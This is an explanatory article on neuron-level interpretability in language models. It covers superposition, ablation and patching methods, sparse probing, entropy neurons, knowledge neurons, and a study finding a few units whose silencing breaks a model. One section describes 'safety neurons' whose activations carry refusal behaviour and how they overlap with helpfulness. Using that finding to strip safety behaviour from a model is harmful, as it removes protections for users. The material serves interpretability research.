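# Neurons as Variables in Language Models: Function, Knowledge and Edit Neurons, and How Far Neuron-Level Intervention Can Be Trusted

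## Neurons and program variables

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, in a text. Its predictions depend on billions of parameters, numbers that are set automatically during training, so no engineer can point to the line of code that makes a model answer "Paris" when a user asks for the capital of France. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find explanations for such answers in the trained network. One of its early ideas concerns neurons, individual numbers that a network computes between input and output. If each neuron had one meaning, it would resemble a variable in a computer program, which holds one piece of information that an engineer can read or overwrite.

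Researchers have reported neurons in language models that encode a function, a fact, a grammatical feature or a particular language, and neurons linked to hallucination (fluent statements that are false). Some have also tried to correct a fact or remove a concept by changing the neurons. This would take much less compute than retraining, but it is hard to show that changing a few neurons has the claimed effect and no others.

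### The MLP block

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers, a vector, for each token of the text and updates it layer by layer. This vector, h, is the model's running state; the technical name is the residual stream. Each layer has two parts that read the running state and add something to it. Attention heads move information from one token's position to another's. The MLP block, or feed-forward network (FFN), works on each position separately. It accounts for about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters, according to Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. Leaving out constant terms, the block computes

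FFN(h) = f(hW₁)W₂

Suppose h has 1,024 coordinates. The matrix W₁ turns it into a longer vector, usually four times as long (*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025). The activation function f then acts on each coordinate separately. A simple choice of f is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Each coordinate of f(hW₁) is a neuron, and its value on a given token is its activation. The matrix W₂ brings the vector back to 1,024 coordinates, and the model adds the result to its running state.

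The same formula can be written as a sum over neurons, a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …, where aᵢ is the activation of neuron i and vᵢ is row i of W₂. The input vector kᵢ, a column of W₁, determines when neuron i is active, and the neuron adds its output vector vᵢ to the running state in proportion to its activation.

Geva and colleagues interpreted each such pair as an entry in a memory. The column kᵢ is a key, which matches some pattern in the text so far, and the row vᵢ is a value, which favours certain next words. They tested this interpretation on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 neurons per layer. For 160 randomly chosen keys, they collected the 25 training fragments that activated each key most strongly and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key, and an average of 3.6 per key. In lower layers the patterns were mostly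 shallow, such as a shared last word. In upper layers they were more often about a topic, such as television shows. For one key, most of the top fragments ended in "press", whether the sentence was about buttons or journalists.

The evidence for the values is weaker. To find which word a value favours, the researchers multiplied vᵢ by the matrix that turns the model's final state into word probabilities. In the lower ten layers, the top word almost never matched the word that followed the key's strongest fragment. From layer 11, the match rate rose to 3.5%, far above chance (0.0004%), but nearly all neurons still showed no match.

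A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, or hundreds at once. In at least 68% of examples, the layer's top word differed from the top word of every individual neuron in it. Because the block adds up hundreds of contributions, a neuron with a readable key and value can still have little effect on the output.

### The analogy with a program

In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (June 2022), Chris Olah of the AI company Anthropic compared studying a neural network to reverse engineering a program without its source code. In his analogy, the parameters correspond to the compiled program, the architecture to the processor that runs it, and the activations to the program's memory. A neuron or a "feature direction", which is a fixed combination of several neurons, corresponds to a variable.

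Olah's argument for taking the analogy seriously starts from the fact that nobody can check a network or a large program on every possible input. Programmers can still understand a program because its code is a finite description of what it does on all inputs. But they can read the code only if they know what its variables represent. For example, y = x + 5 means nothing to someone who doesn't know what x and y are. A reverse engineer working from raw memory must first divide it into variables and then work out what each one represents. Similarly, a parameter that connects two neurons is meaningful only if the neurons are. Olah concluded that finding interpretable neurons is arguably the central task of the field.

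In *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk on image-recognition networks, Olah described a car detector that takes its input from a window detector above and a wheel detector below. He said the pictures researchers attach to such neurons serve as variable names, while the weights are the actual code. A name like "car detector" is a useful guess about what a neuron represents, but to confirm it, a researcher has to examine the neuron's inputs and how the rest of the network uses its output.

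### Why a neuron might have a meaning of its own

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is French" or "this name is a city". The term has no agreed definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions and used one in which a feature is any property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. They admitted that this definition is slightly circular, but it usefully excludes arbitrary mixtures of features, such as "car plus cat".

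Features could lie along any direction in activation space, but the activation function gives us a reason to look for them on single neurons. A vector that doesn't pass through an activation function, such as the residual stream, can be multiplied by any invertible matrix M without changing what the network computes, as long as the weights that read the vector are multiplied by the inverse of M. Since this changes what every coordinate holds, we have no particular reason to expect any single coordinate of such a vector to have a meaning.

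The trick fails inside the MLP block because f acts on each coordinate separately, so f(hW₁M)M⁻¹W₂ is in general a different function from f(hW₁)W₂. (Reordering the neurons doesn't change the function, and with ReLU, neither does rescaling them by positive factors.) The individual coordinates are therefore special directions, and are said to form a privileged basis. Elhage and colleagues use the word "neuron" only for coordinates in such a basis. Olah compares neurons to bytes, because processors have instructions that act on whole bytes, which encourages programmers to keep one thing in each byte.

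A privileged basis encourages meaningful neurons but does not guarantee them. In the same note, Olah wrote that many neurons cannot be understood individually because they are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. In the talk, he called his own picture of meaningful neurons "overly optimistic" for this reason and added that the problem is much more common in transformers than in image networks. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review by some thirty researchers, went further and concluded that networks do not naturally decompose into neurons, attention heads or layers.

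### Superposition

The usual explanation of polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. An n-dimensional space has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. A network can use these extra directions if its features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. A slight overlap between two features then does little harm, because they seldom occur together. Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them. When the features were common, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, they kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, they kept all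 five, arranged as a pentagon.

A case with three features and two neurons is small enough to work by hand. For three equally important and equally sparse features, the best arrangement in two dimensions is an equilateral triangle:

- feature A lies along (1, 0)
- feature B lies along (-0.5, 0.87)
- feature C lies along (-0.5, -0.87)

The left-hand number is the activation of neuron 1 and the right-hand number is that of neuron 2. Suppose the next layer detects a feature by multiplying each activation by the corresponding number in that feature's direction, adding the products, and replacing a negative total with zero. If only A is present, the detector for A outputs 1, while the totals for B and C are both -0.5 and become zero. The same holds for B and C, so the network can tell the three features apart when they occur one at a time. When A and B are both present, they interfere with each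 other, and their detectors each output only 0.5.

Now silence one neuron at a time by setting it to zero.

| | Only A present | Only B present | Only C present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both neurons intact | A = 1 | B = 1 | C = 1 |
| Neuron 2 silenced | A = 1 | B = 0.25, C = 0.25 | B = 0.25, C = 0.25 |
| Neuron 1 silenced | nothing | B = 0.75 | C = 0.75 |

Silencing neuron 2 leaves A untouched and makes B and C identical, since both become (-0.5, 0). Silencing neuron 1 erases A and weakens B and C by a quarter. A researcher who tested neuron 1 only on texts that contain A would see A vanish and might well call neuron 1 "the A neuron". Even a test on B and C could miss the damage if it recorded only whether the strongest detector was still the right one, because B and C would both pass. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn against all-or-nothing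 measures such as accuracy because real effects can stay below the threshold.

The triangle requires negative activations, which a ReLU rules out. When Elhage and colleagues put a ReLU on the hidden layer, some networks stored three features in two neurons as a binary code, in which one feature activates both neurons and each of the others activates a different one. Silencing either neuron still affects two features, erasing one and making another look like the third.

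A neuron can be polysemantic even if each feature it represents is confined to that neuron. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes a hypothetical case of 100 neurons that each represent one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. The two kinds of text never mix, and the running state already indicates which kind is present. Silencing one of these neurons would remove both of its features, but tests on code would show only the loss of the Python feature.

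Elhage and colleagues wrote that it is very unclear what generalises from their toy networks to real ones, and Sharkey and colleagues leave open whether superposition is a true account or only a useful one. The superposition hypothesis has still shaped the field's tools, above all sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations using a few features from a long learned list.

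### Ways to change a neuron

Studies of neurons use five main interventions, and the same neuron can look important under one and idle under another.

**Zero ablation** sets a neuron's activation to zero. It is the simplest method, but there is no particular reason to treat zero as the neuron's "absent" value, and *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that zero ablation can push a model well outside its normal states. The model may then fail because of the unusual state, regardless of what the neuron does.

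**Mean ablation** replaces the activation with its average over a set of texts. This keeps the model closer to normal operation, but it removes only the information that varies across those texts. If all the texts are English, for example, the neuron's constant contribution to "this is English" remains. The result therefore depends on which texts are used.

**Amplification** multiplies a neuron's activation by a factor above one. In the triangle, suppose that only B is present and a researcher multiplies neuron 1 by five. The detector for B rises from 1 to 2, and the detector for C rises from 0 to 0.5 even though C is not in the text. In this example, the detector for C stays at 0 for factors up to three.

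**Activation patching** means copying an activation in from another input. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in", saves some activations, and inserts them while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, these activations carry information about the landmark. Both prompts are English sentences about a location, so the experiment holds those properties fixed, which ablation cannot do. A variant, resample ablation, inserts activations from many other inputs and averages the *effects*. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) stresses that this is quite different from inserting one average activation.

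**A permanent weight change** alters the model's parameters. An engineer can change column kᵢ of W₁, which affects when the neuron is active, or row vᵢ of W₂, which affects what it adds. Setting vᵢ to zero has the same effect as zero-ablating the neuron on every token of every later text. In the model that Geva and colleagues studied, 10% to 50% of a layer's neurons were active on a typical input, so the average neuron was active on a similar share of inputs. Editing such a neuron to change one fact would affect all of those inputs.

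### Four tests of a claim about neurons

Suppose a researcher claims that a certain set of neurons is responsible for a certain behaviour. Four separate tests bear on the claim.

- *Necessity*: the behaviour fails without the neurons.
- *Sufficiency*: the neurons can produce the behaviour where it was absent.
- *Specificity*: the neurons do little else.
- *Stability*: a repeated search, with other examples or another method, finds the same neurons again.

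Even in a simple circuit, a component can be necessary for an output without being sufficient, or sufficient without being necessary. If the output requires both A and B, each is necessary but neither is sufficient, and the reverse is true if either one is enough. Heimersheim and Nanda use these two cases to show that restoring activations and disrupting them test different things. The second case occurs in real models. When researchers disable some attention heads, backup heads take over part of the work, and in one set of experiments they compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. Ablation then shows only about 30% of what the original component contributed. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves, for a simplified one-block model, that patching measures an effect that depends on how much a component differs between two matched inputs, while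 ablation measures one that depends on how much it contributes on one of them. Without further assumptions, neither quantity sets a limit on the other.

Sufficiency is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a single neuron in the next layer maps the combination to "Prize". Copying that neuron's activation into a run on unrelated words is enough to restore the answer, even though the head and both words are also necessary in the original run. A neuron that passes this test may therefore not be a knowledge neuron, meaning one that holds a fact, because other parts of the model may have put the answer together.

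In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) measured specificity, stability and necessity in five models on six tasks, ranging from addition to multiple-choice science questions. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they gave every neuron an attribution score, which uses gradients or a similar signal to estimate how much the neuron contributed to the answer, and kept the top 10%. The task's set consisted of the neurons kept in at least half of the examples. Because silencing any large group of neurons is likely to do some harm, they compared the damage from silencing this set with the damage from silencing a random set of the same size. They repeated the procedure with attention heads and whole MLP blocks in place of neurons.

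The larger units were stable across examples but hardly specific to a task. With one attribution method, the recurring units made up a median of 88.6% of the selection for a single example, but silencing a task's own set reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than silencing the sets of other tasks. Individual neurons were specific, with a gap of 29.4 points, but unstable, since the recurring neurons made up a median of only 3.9% of the selection for a single example. A second attribution method gave similar results for neurons, with a median of 4.5% and a gap of 26.8 points.

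Most of these sets passed the necessity test, so the test did not reveal either failure. On a Boolean logic task, by contrast, the larger units recurred reliably, but silencing them did little more harm than silencing random ones. On a task where the model must identify which of two people receives an object, silencing the neurons the search had selected did not change accuracy.

Stability across methods was also poor. For the same task in the same model, the neuron sets from the two attribution methods had an average overlap of 0.16, where 1 means identical sets and 0 means no neurons in common. Two research groups studying the same behaviour in the same model could therefore publish largely different lists of neurons just because they used different, respectable methods.

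## Neurons that seem to have one function: activations, weights and ablation

The easiest way to guess what a neuron does is to look for a pattern in the texts that activate it, as Geva and colleagues did with their keys. This takes little compute and leaves the model unchanged, but it shows only a correlation. The neuron's weights and the effects of ablating it provide further evidence, and the best-supported claims combine all three kinds.

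### A single unit for sentiment

The best-known early example comes from a recurrent network rather than a transformer. A recurrent network processes a text piece by piece and keeps a running summary of it in a fixed set of numbers, the values of its units. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained one with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon product reviews. Its only training task was to predict the next byte, roughly the next character, without labels showing which reviews were favourable.

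The researchers then fitted a simple classifier to the units, with a penalty that favours using few of them, and noticed that one unit tracked sentiment. On IMDB film reviews, its final values formed two clearly separated groups, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A threshold on this value alone classified 92.30% of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units.

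Radford and colleagues took this to suggest that one unit held almost everything the model retained about sentiment. The comparison supports the slightly weaker claim that one unit is enough to predict sentiment. The other 4,095 units might carry the same information. Ruling that out would require fitting the classifier without the sentiment unit and checking whether its accuracy fell.

The researchers also held the unit at a fixed value while the model wrote new reviews. The reviews were full of praise when the unit was held at its positive extreme and were complaints when it was held at its negative extreme. The control was imperfect. One "negative" review opens with "Great little item" before it complains about fitting the item to a crib. The researchers suspected that the cause was an imbalance in the training data, which contained more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star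 reviews.

By the four tests, this is fairly good evidence of sufficiency. The researchers did not silence the unit, so they did not test necessity, and they did not measure whether holding it fixed changed anything besides sentiment. There are also reasons to expect an unusually clean result from this model. It was trained only on reviews, and sentiment is very useful for predicting their text. Its update rule also acts on each unit separately, which the researchers noted may encourage it to represent a feature with a single unit. A language model trained on all kinds of text has to represent many more features.

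### Sparse probing

Researchers found the sentiment unit more or less by accident. Sparse probing is a way to search for such units deliberately. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of a text from a model's activations, and a k-sparse probe uses at most k neurons. If a probe with k = 1 predicts the property well, its neuron is a candidate for representing that property.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* applied this method to seven models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers probed for more than 100 features, including the language of a text, the part of speech of a word and the occupation of a named person. For each feature, they labelled a set of texts, recorded the activations, and discarded the neurons whose average activation hardly differed between texts with and without the feature. For small k, they then used an exact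 algorithm to find the best subset of the remaining neurons. For larger k, they trained a probe, dropped the neurons with the smallest coefficients, and repeated. They scored each probe on held-out texts.

The score depends heavily on which texts serve as negative examples. If a researcher looks for a politician neuron using only names, half of them politicians' names, the probe may pick a neuron for politics in general, because nothing in the data separates politicians from politics. If the negative examples are random words, the probe may pick a neuron for people.

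One neuron in the study, for example, identified the titles of scientific papers with a score above 0.95 out of 1, where the score combines the share of true titles found with the share of detections that are correct. But when the researchers counted its activations over all the text, fewer than half were on titles. The rest were on section headings, which are so rare among randomly sampled words that they barely affected the score. Probes also suggested that some neurons picked out the names of athletes in particular sports, but most of these responded to any word connected with the sport, and the supposed hockey neuron appeared to be a neuron for Canada.

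The study found its clearest polysemantic neurons by probing for 21 compound terms, such as "social security" and "prime factors", whose meaning differs from that of the separate words. For each term, many single neurons distinguished the full phrase from phrases containing only one of the two words. On a wider range of text, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. Three neurons that each responded to "social security" and much else identified the phrase almost perfectly when their activations were added together, because their other triggers differed. The researchers believed this was the first example of superposition across neurons in a real language model.

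But a probe that works with three neurons and fails with one doesn't prove superposition. A model could represent "living female footballer" with one neuron for living people, one for women and one for football. Each neuron would then have a clear meaning, and the probe's results would look much the same as under superposition.

The study's best candidates for neurons with one meaning were in the middle layers and responded to the kind of text in the model's input. One was active on the word "return" in Go code but not in code written in other programming languages. Another was active on French text. When the researchers fixed such a neuron at zero, the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose on the relevant kind of text and hardly changed on other kinds.

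Silencing one French neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, but by only 0.2% in the largest, which has about 524,000, even though the neuron in the largest model is still a good detector of French. Other neurons may carry the same information, and a probe that looks for the smallest sufficient set need not include them. Other parts of the model may also compensate after the ablation. In either case, how well a neuron predicts a property is a poor guide to the effect of removing it.

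The researchers also avoided claiming that even these neurons had exactly one meaning. The French neuron, for instance, responded to French names in English text. To rule out every rare second meaning, someone would have to search billions of tokens, including kinds of text where nobody expects the neuron to be active.

### Descriptions written by language models

Probing requires a researcher to decide in advance what to look for. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, tried the opposite approach and asked GPT-4 to describe every neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older model with 307,200 of them. Their procedure had three steps:

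1. GPT-4 received text excerpts that activated a neuron strongly, along with the neuron's activation on each token, and wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to.
2. GPT-4 then received only the description and some further excerpts, and predicted the neuron's activation on each token.
3. The score was the correlation between the predicted and the real activations, so a perfect prediction would score 1 and an uninformative one about 0.

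Most descriptions scored poorly. Just over 1,000 neurons, about a third of one percent of the total, had descriptions that scored 0.8 or more.

A high score means that someone who has read the description can roughly predict when the neuron will be active. The score doesn't measure how the neuron affects the model's output. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, therefore tested descriptions in two ways. If a neuron represents the names of European cities, for example, it should be active on all such names and on nothing else. And if the model uses the neuron to represent them, copying its activation from a text about one city into a text about something else should change how the model continues. They tested some of the highest-scoring descriptions from the OpenAI study. Even these had high error rates on the first test, and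 the neurons showed little or no causal effect of the kind the descriptions implied on the second.

The first failure occurs because descriptions start from the texts that activate a neuron most strongly, and these depend on which texts the researcher searched. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a transformer that Google trained to fill in missing words. For each coordinate they examined in the model's internal vectors, they collected the sentences with the highest values from several datasets. The top sentences for a coordinate often had an obvious theme within one dataset but a quite different, equally obvious theme in another.

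They traced the effect partly to the datasets, each of which covers only a narrow slice of possible English sentences. The top-ranked sentences are the ones in that slice that lie furthest along a certain direction, and they may well resemble each other for reasons that don't hold elsewhere. A researcher using only one dataset would have had no sign that anything was wrong. The same illusion appeared for combinations of several coordinates.

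An MLP neuron's strongest activations can also be misleading, even though the argument for a privileged basis applies to MLP neurons and not to BERT's internal vectors. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* describes a compound-word neuron that responded to "prime factors" and to many other phrases in a sample of 300 million tokens. In a larger sample of ten billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on a fragment of German words that begin with "Schönhe". A description based on those 20 examples would have been badly wrong about the neuron, even though it fit the examples.

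Newer methods address both weaknesses. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025), by Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, groups a neuron's activating texts by similarity and describes each group separately, so a neuron with several unrelated triggers gets several descriptions instead of one. To capture a neuron's causal effect, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, described it by the words that become more likely when it is amplified, or by the words that its output vector promotes. These descriptions predicted the effect of an intervention better than descriptions based on activating texts, and combining the two kinds worked best overall.

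A list of the words a neuron favours describes its function only if the neuron acts by favouring words. Some neurons with a large effect on the output hardly do this at all.

### Entropy neurons: a function read from the weights

Entropy measures how spread out a model's predictions are. It is low when nearly all the probability is on one token and high when many tokens are about equally likely. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) explained how certain neurons in the last layers control entropy in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*.

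After the last layer, a transformer normalises its running state, essentially dividing it by its length so that the result always has about the same size. It then multiplies the normalised state by the unembedding matrix to get a score for each token in the vocabulary, and converts these scores into probabilities. The differences between scores determine the probabilities, so shrinking all scores by the same factor keeps their order but makes the prediction less confident.

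A neuron in the last layer can therefore affect the prediction in two ways. Its output vector can directly raise the scores of some tokens relative to others. It can also make the running state longer, so that the normalisation divides everything by a larger number and all the scores shrink.

The weights of entropy neurons suggest that they use the second route. Their output vectors are unusually long but favour no token in particular, because they point in directions that the unembedding matrix maps almost to zero. Training usually discourages large weights that have no effect, but the normalisation step can explain why these vectors are long.

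Suppose, for example, that the running state has length 10 and that three tokens have scores of 4, 2 and 0. Their probabilities are then 87%, 12% and 2%. An entropy neuron adds a vector of length 17.3, perpendicular to the running state and in a direction that the unembedding matrix maps to zero. By Pythagoras' theorem, the new state has length 20. The normalisation therefore divides by twice as much, which halves the scores to 2, 1 and 0 and changes the probabilities to 67%, 24% and 9%. The first token is still the most likely, but by a much smaller margin.

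To separate the two routes, the researchers mean-ablated a neuron and measured the change in the prediction, once normally and once with the normalisation factor held at its original value. If a neuron works by the direct route, the two measurements should be nearly the same. Holding the factor fixed removed most of the effect for entropy neurons. The researchers found entropy neurons in several model families, at sizes up to 7 billion parameters. They also found a related group, token frequency neurons, which move the prediction towards or away from the overall distribution of token frequencies.

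This is better evidence than a list of activating texts, because the weights made it possible to predict specific results of the ablation, including which part of the effect should disappear under which condition. An accuracy test would mostly miss these neurons, since they seldom change which token scores highest. Intervening on them is likely to have broad effects, because the normalisation rescales every token's score, whatever the text is about.

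### Safety neurons

Some researchers have also looked for neurons behind behaviours more complex than the functions above, such as refusing harmful requests. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, compared models before and after safety training. They recorded each neuron's activations in both versions during text generation and ranked the neurons by how much these activations differed. Then, while the version without safety training wrote an answer, they replaced the activations of selected neurons with those from the trained version at every token.

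Copying about 5% of the neurons restored 90% of the safety that training had added. The same neurons worked on sets of harmful requests that the researchers had not used to find them, which is evidence that their effect is stable across examples.

A model with 7 billion parameters typically has around 350,000 neurons in its MLP blocks, so 5% is more than 17,000 neurons. The copied activations also came from a model that had processed the request with all its safety training in place. As with the neuron that completes "Nobel Peace", other parts of that model may have done much of the computation before the signal reached the selected neurons.

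When the researchers used the same method to search for neurons responsible for helpfulness, they found substantial overlap with the safety neurons, although the two behaviours required different activations of the shared neurons. They offered this as an explanation of the "alignment tax", in which training a model to be safer can make it less helpful. If they are right, silencing the "safety neurons" would affect more than safety, since many of them also serve helpfulness. In that case, a variable corresponds to a pattern of activation values across thousands of neurons, and a list of the neurons involved omits most of that pattern.

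### Neurons that help or hinder a task

Li, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, used far fewer neurons and included a group that earlier searches had ignored. They reasoned that a model's score on a task might depend both on "good neurons", which push the model towards the right answer, and on "bad neurons", which push it away.

They worked with multiple-choice questions on four tasks: naming the type of an entity (such as a person or an organisation), dividing sentences into phrases, judging sentiment and common-sense reasoning. A model can get a question right by luck, so they asked each question three times, with the options in a different order each time. They used five questions per task to score the neurons. Each neuron got a positive or negative attribution score for its effect on the probability of the correct option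 relative to the other three, and they added up its scores. They then changed 100 neurons, about 0.03% of the MLP neurons in the smaller models, and measured accuracy on 100 new questions per task. To impair a model, they silenced good neurons and doubled the activations of bad ones, and to improve it they did the reverse.

In LLaMA 2-7B, the impairment reduced accuracy on entity types from 60% to about 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy on sentiment fell from 56% to about 19%, which is worse than guessing, so the changed neurons must have pushed the model towards wrong answers as well as removing its ability to find right ones. The improvements were smaller, with accuracy rising from 60% to about 75% on entity types but only from 43% to 46% on dividing sentences. Changing 100 random neurons had almost no effect.

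These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers tried eleven mixtures of good and bad neurons for each task and reported the best. With 300 question variants per task, a gain of three percentage points is about ten more correct answers, and picking the best of eleven mixtures could produce part of that gain by chance.

The study's most useful results are about side effects. Some neurons appeared in the lists for more than one task, and the researchers tested 100 of these shared neurons separately. The table gives the average relative loss of accuracy across the four tasks.

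| Model | Each task's own neurons | Shared neurons |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2-7B | 51% | 39% |
| Baichuan 2-7B | 54% | 53% |
| LLaMA 2-13B | 33% | 15% |

In Baichuan 2-7B, ablating neurons common to several tasks reduced performance nearly as much as ablating neurons chosen for the task being tested. All four tasks used the same format, with a worked example, four options and an instruction to reply with a letter, so some of the shared neurons may simply help the model answer multiple-choice questions.

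A comparison with an earlier search method, QRNCA, makes this more plausible. QRNCA selects neurons that raise the probability of the correct letter, without comparing it with the other options. On 300 questions about entity types, amplifying these neurons raised the probability of the correct letter by an average of 139%, but also raised that of the wrong letters by 106%. Silencing them lowered the probability of all four letters in 272 of the 300 questions. Apparently, these neurons mainly made the model more likely to answer with any letter at all. With the good and bad neurons that Li and colleagues selected, the probability of the correct letter rose by 184% and that of the wrong letters fell by 21%.

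After the researchers removed the shared neurons, the remaining ones mainly affected their own task but still affected others. In LLaMA 2-7B, they changed 500 neurons to improve common-sense reasoning. Accuracy on that task rose by 11% relative to its starting point, while accuracy on sentiment fell by 18%. Changing 1,200 neurons for sentiment raised sentiment accuracy by 11% but lowered common-sense reasoning accuracy by 12%. In both cases, the other task lost more than the intended task gained, which the researchers would have missed if they had tested each set only on its own task.

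### Units that the whole model depends on

In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of neurons whose loss would break a model altogether. They studied 21 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. They added random noise to the model's input 100 times and ranked every unit by how much its activation changed. They then set the units to zero in order of rank, one more each time, until the model failed.

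Failure meant a tenfold rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The sets that caused failure contained between 3 and 45 units. In Gemma-7B, silencing three units raised the perplexity on Wikipedia text from 10 to about 6 × 10²¹. The paper's summary reports this rise of 20 orders of magnitude for a model with 72 billion parameters, but in the detailed results the largest model's perplexity rose from 10 to about 22,000. It took 45 silenced units to make Qwen2.5-32B fail, and its perplexity reached only about 100.

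The units worked as a group. In two of the models, the researchers silenced every combination of the four units they had found. The table shows the perplexity for the most harmful combination of each size.

| Units silenced | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| One | 18.5 | 13.7 |
| Two | 19.7 | 14.2 |
| Three | 24.9 | 30.2 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

These models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so guessing at random would give a perplexity of about 128,000. With all four units silenced, both models had an even higher perplexity. But no single unit is necessary, so silencing them one at a time would have made all four look unimportant.

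These units are probably not neurons in the usual sense. Most of them belong to the W₂ step of the MLP block, so they seem to be coordinates of what the block adds to the running state rather than of its hidden layer. Silencing highly ranked units in the earlier steps of the block did much less damage. In Llama-3.2-1B, silencing the top 1,000 raised the perplexity to about 307. The study's neuron counts also suggest a broader definition, since they imply about 300 million "neurons" in a model with 7 billion parameters, where others count about 350,000.

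It is also unclear what the units do. In Llama-3.3-70B, halving their activations had almost no effect, but setting them to zero raised the perplexity to 3.9 million, from 5.5. Reversing their sign, which changes each activation by twice as much as zeroing it, raised the perplexity only to 26. If the units held information as a variable does, the opposite value should do at least as much harm as no value. The model seems to depend on the size of the activations more than on their sign. Qin and colleagues suggest that the units may be connected with attention sinks, tokens (often the first in a text) on which attention heads place much of their attention regardless of meaning, but they leave this to future work.

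The units do very well on two of the four tests. As a group, they are necessary for everything the researchers measured. In three models with about 70 billion parameters, silencing them reduced scores to exactly zero on seven benchmarks, including tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and programming. The units are also unusually stable. In the most thoroughly tested model, the search found the same three units from 16 different texts in five languages. In two model families, silencing the units found in one version also broke related versions with different training.

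They fail the specificity test completely, and the scores of zero are a sign of this. One of the seven benchmarks uses four-option questions, so a model that had lost all its knowledge but could still name a letter would score about 25% on it. A score of zero means that the model no longer produced usable answers.

In one example from the study, the researchers asked DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B for the capital of France and silenced its three critical units one after another. The model gave "Paris" a probability of 74% with one unit silenced, 46% with two, and 0.0005% with all three, at which point "Paris" had dropped from first place to rank 30,698. With all three silenced, the model responded to every question, including "What is 2 + 2?", with a string of backslashes. Someone who had measured only the answer about France could have wrongly concluded that the three units store the capital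 of France.

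## Knowledge neurons: tracing a fact to a few neurons and silencing them

Silencing those three units removed "Paris" only because it removed every other answer too. To show that some neurons hold a particular fact, a researcher has to start the search from that fact. Dai, Dong and colleagues introduced a method for doing this and coined the term "knowledge neuron" in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021).

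### Scoring every neuron on one fact

"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" studied BERT-base, which has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons each, or 36,864 in total. The paper wrote each fact as a triple, such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin), and turned it into a fill-in-the-blank prompt, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". The public dataset PARAREL supplied an average of 8.63 wordings for each of 34 relations, such as "capital" or "place of birth", which produced 253,448 prompts for 27,738 facts.

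For each prompt, they used a technique called integrated gradients to give every neuron an attribution score. Let a be the neuron's actual activation at the blank, and let P(x) be the probability of the correct answer when a researcher sets that activation to x. The score is

Attr = a ∫₀¹ P′(αa) dα

where P′ is the slope of P. As α goes from 0 to 1, the activation goes from zero to its actual value, and the integral adds up the changes in probability along the way. The researchers approximated the integral with the slopes at 20 evenly spaced points:

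Attr ≈ (a/20) × [P′(a/20) + P′(2a/20) + … + P′(a)]

The slope at a single activation value can be a misleading measure of a neuron's effect. Suppose a neuron's activation is 2, and the probability of "Dublin" is 0.40 with the activation at 0, 0.58 at 1 and 0.60 at 2. The curve is almost flat near 2, so the slope there makes the neuron seem unimportant. Adding up the slopes from 0 to 2 gives about 0.20, the neuron's full effect on the probability.

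The integral of a slope is the total change, so the formula equals P(a) − P(0), which is exactly how much the probability would fall if that neuron alone were silenced. The researchers' scores are probably only estimates of this drop, because they presumably scaled many neurons together. They needed 13.3 seconds for a fact with nine prompts, which is too short for the more than six million runs of the model that changing one neuron at a time would take.

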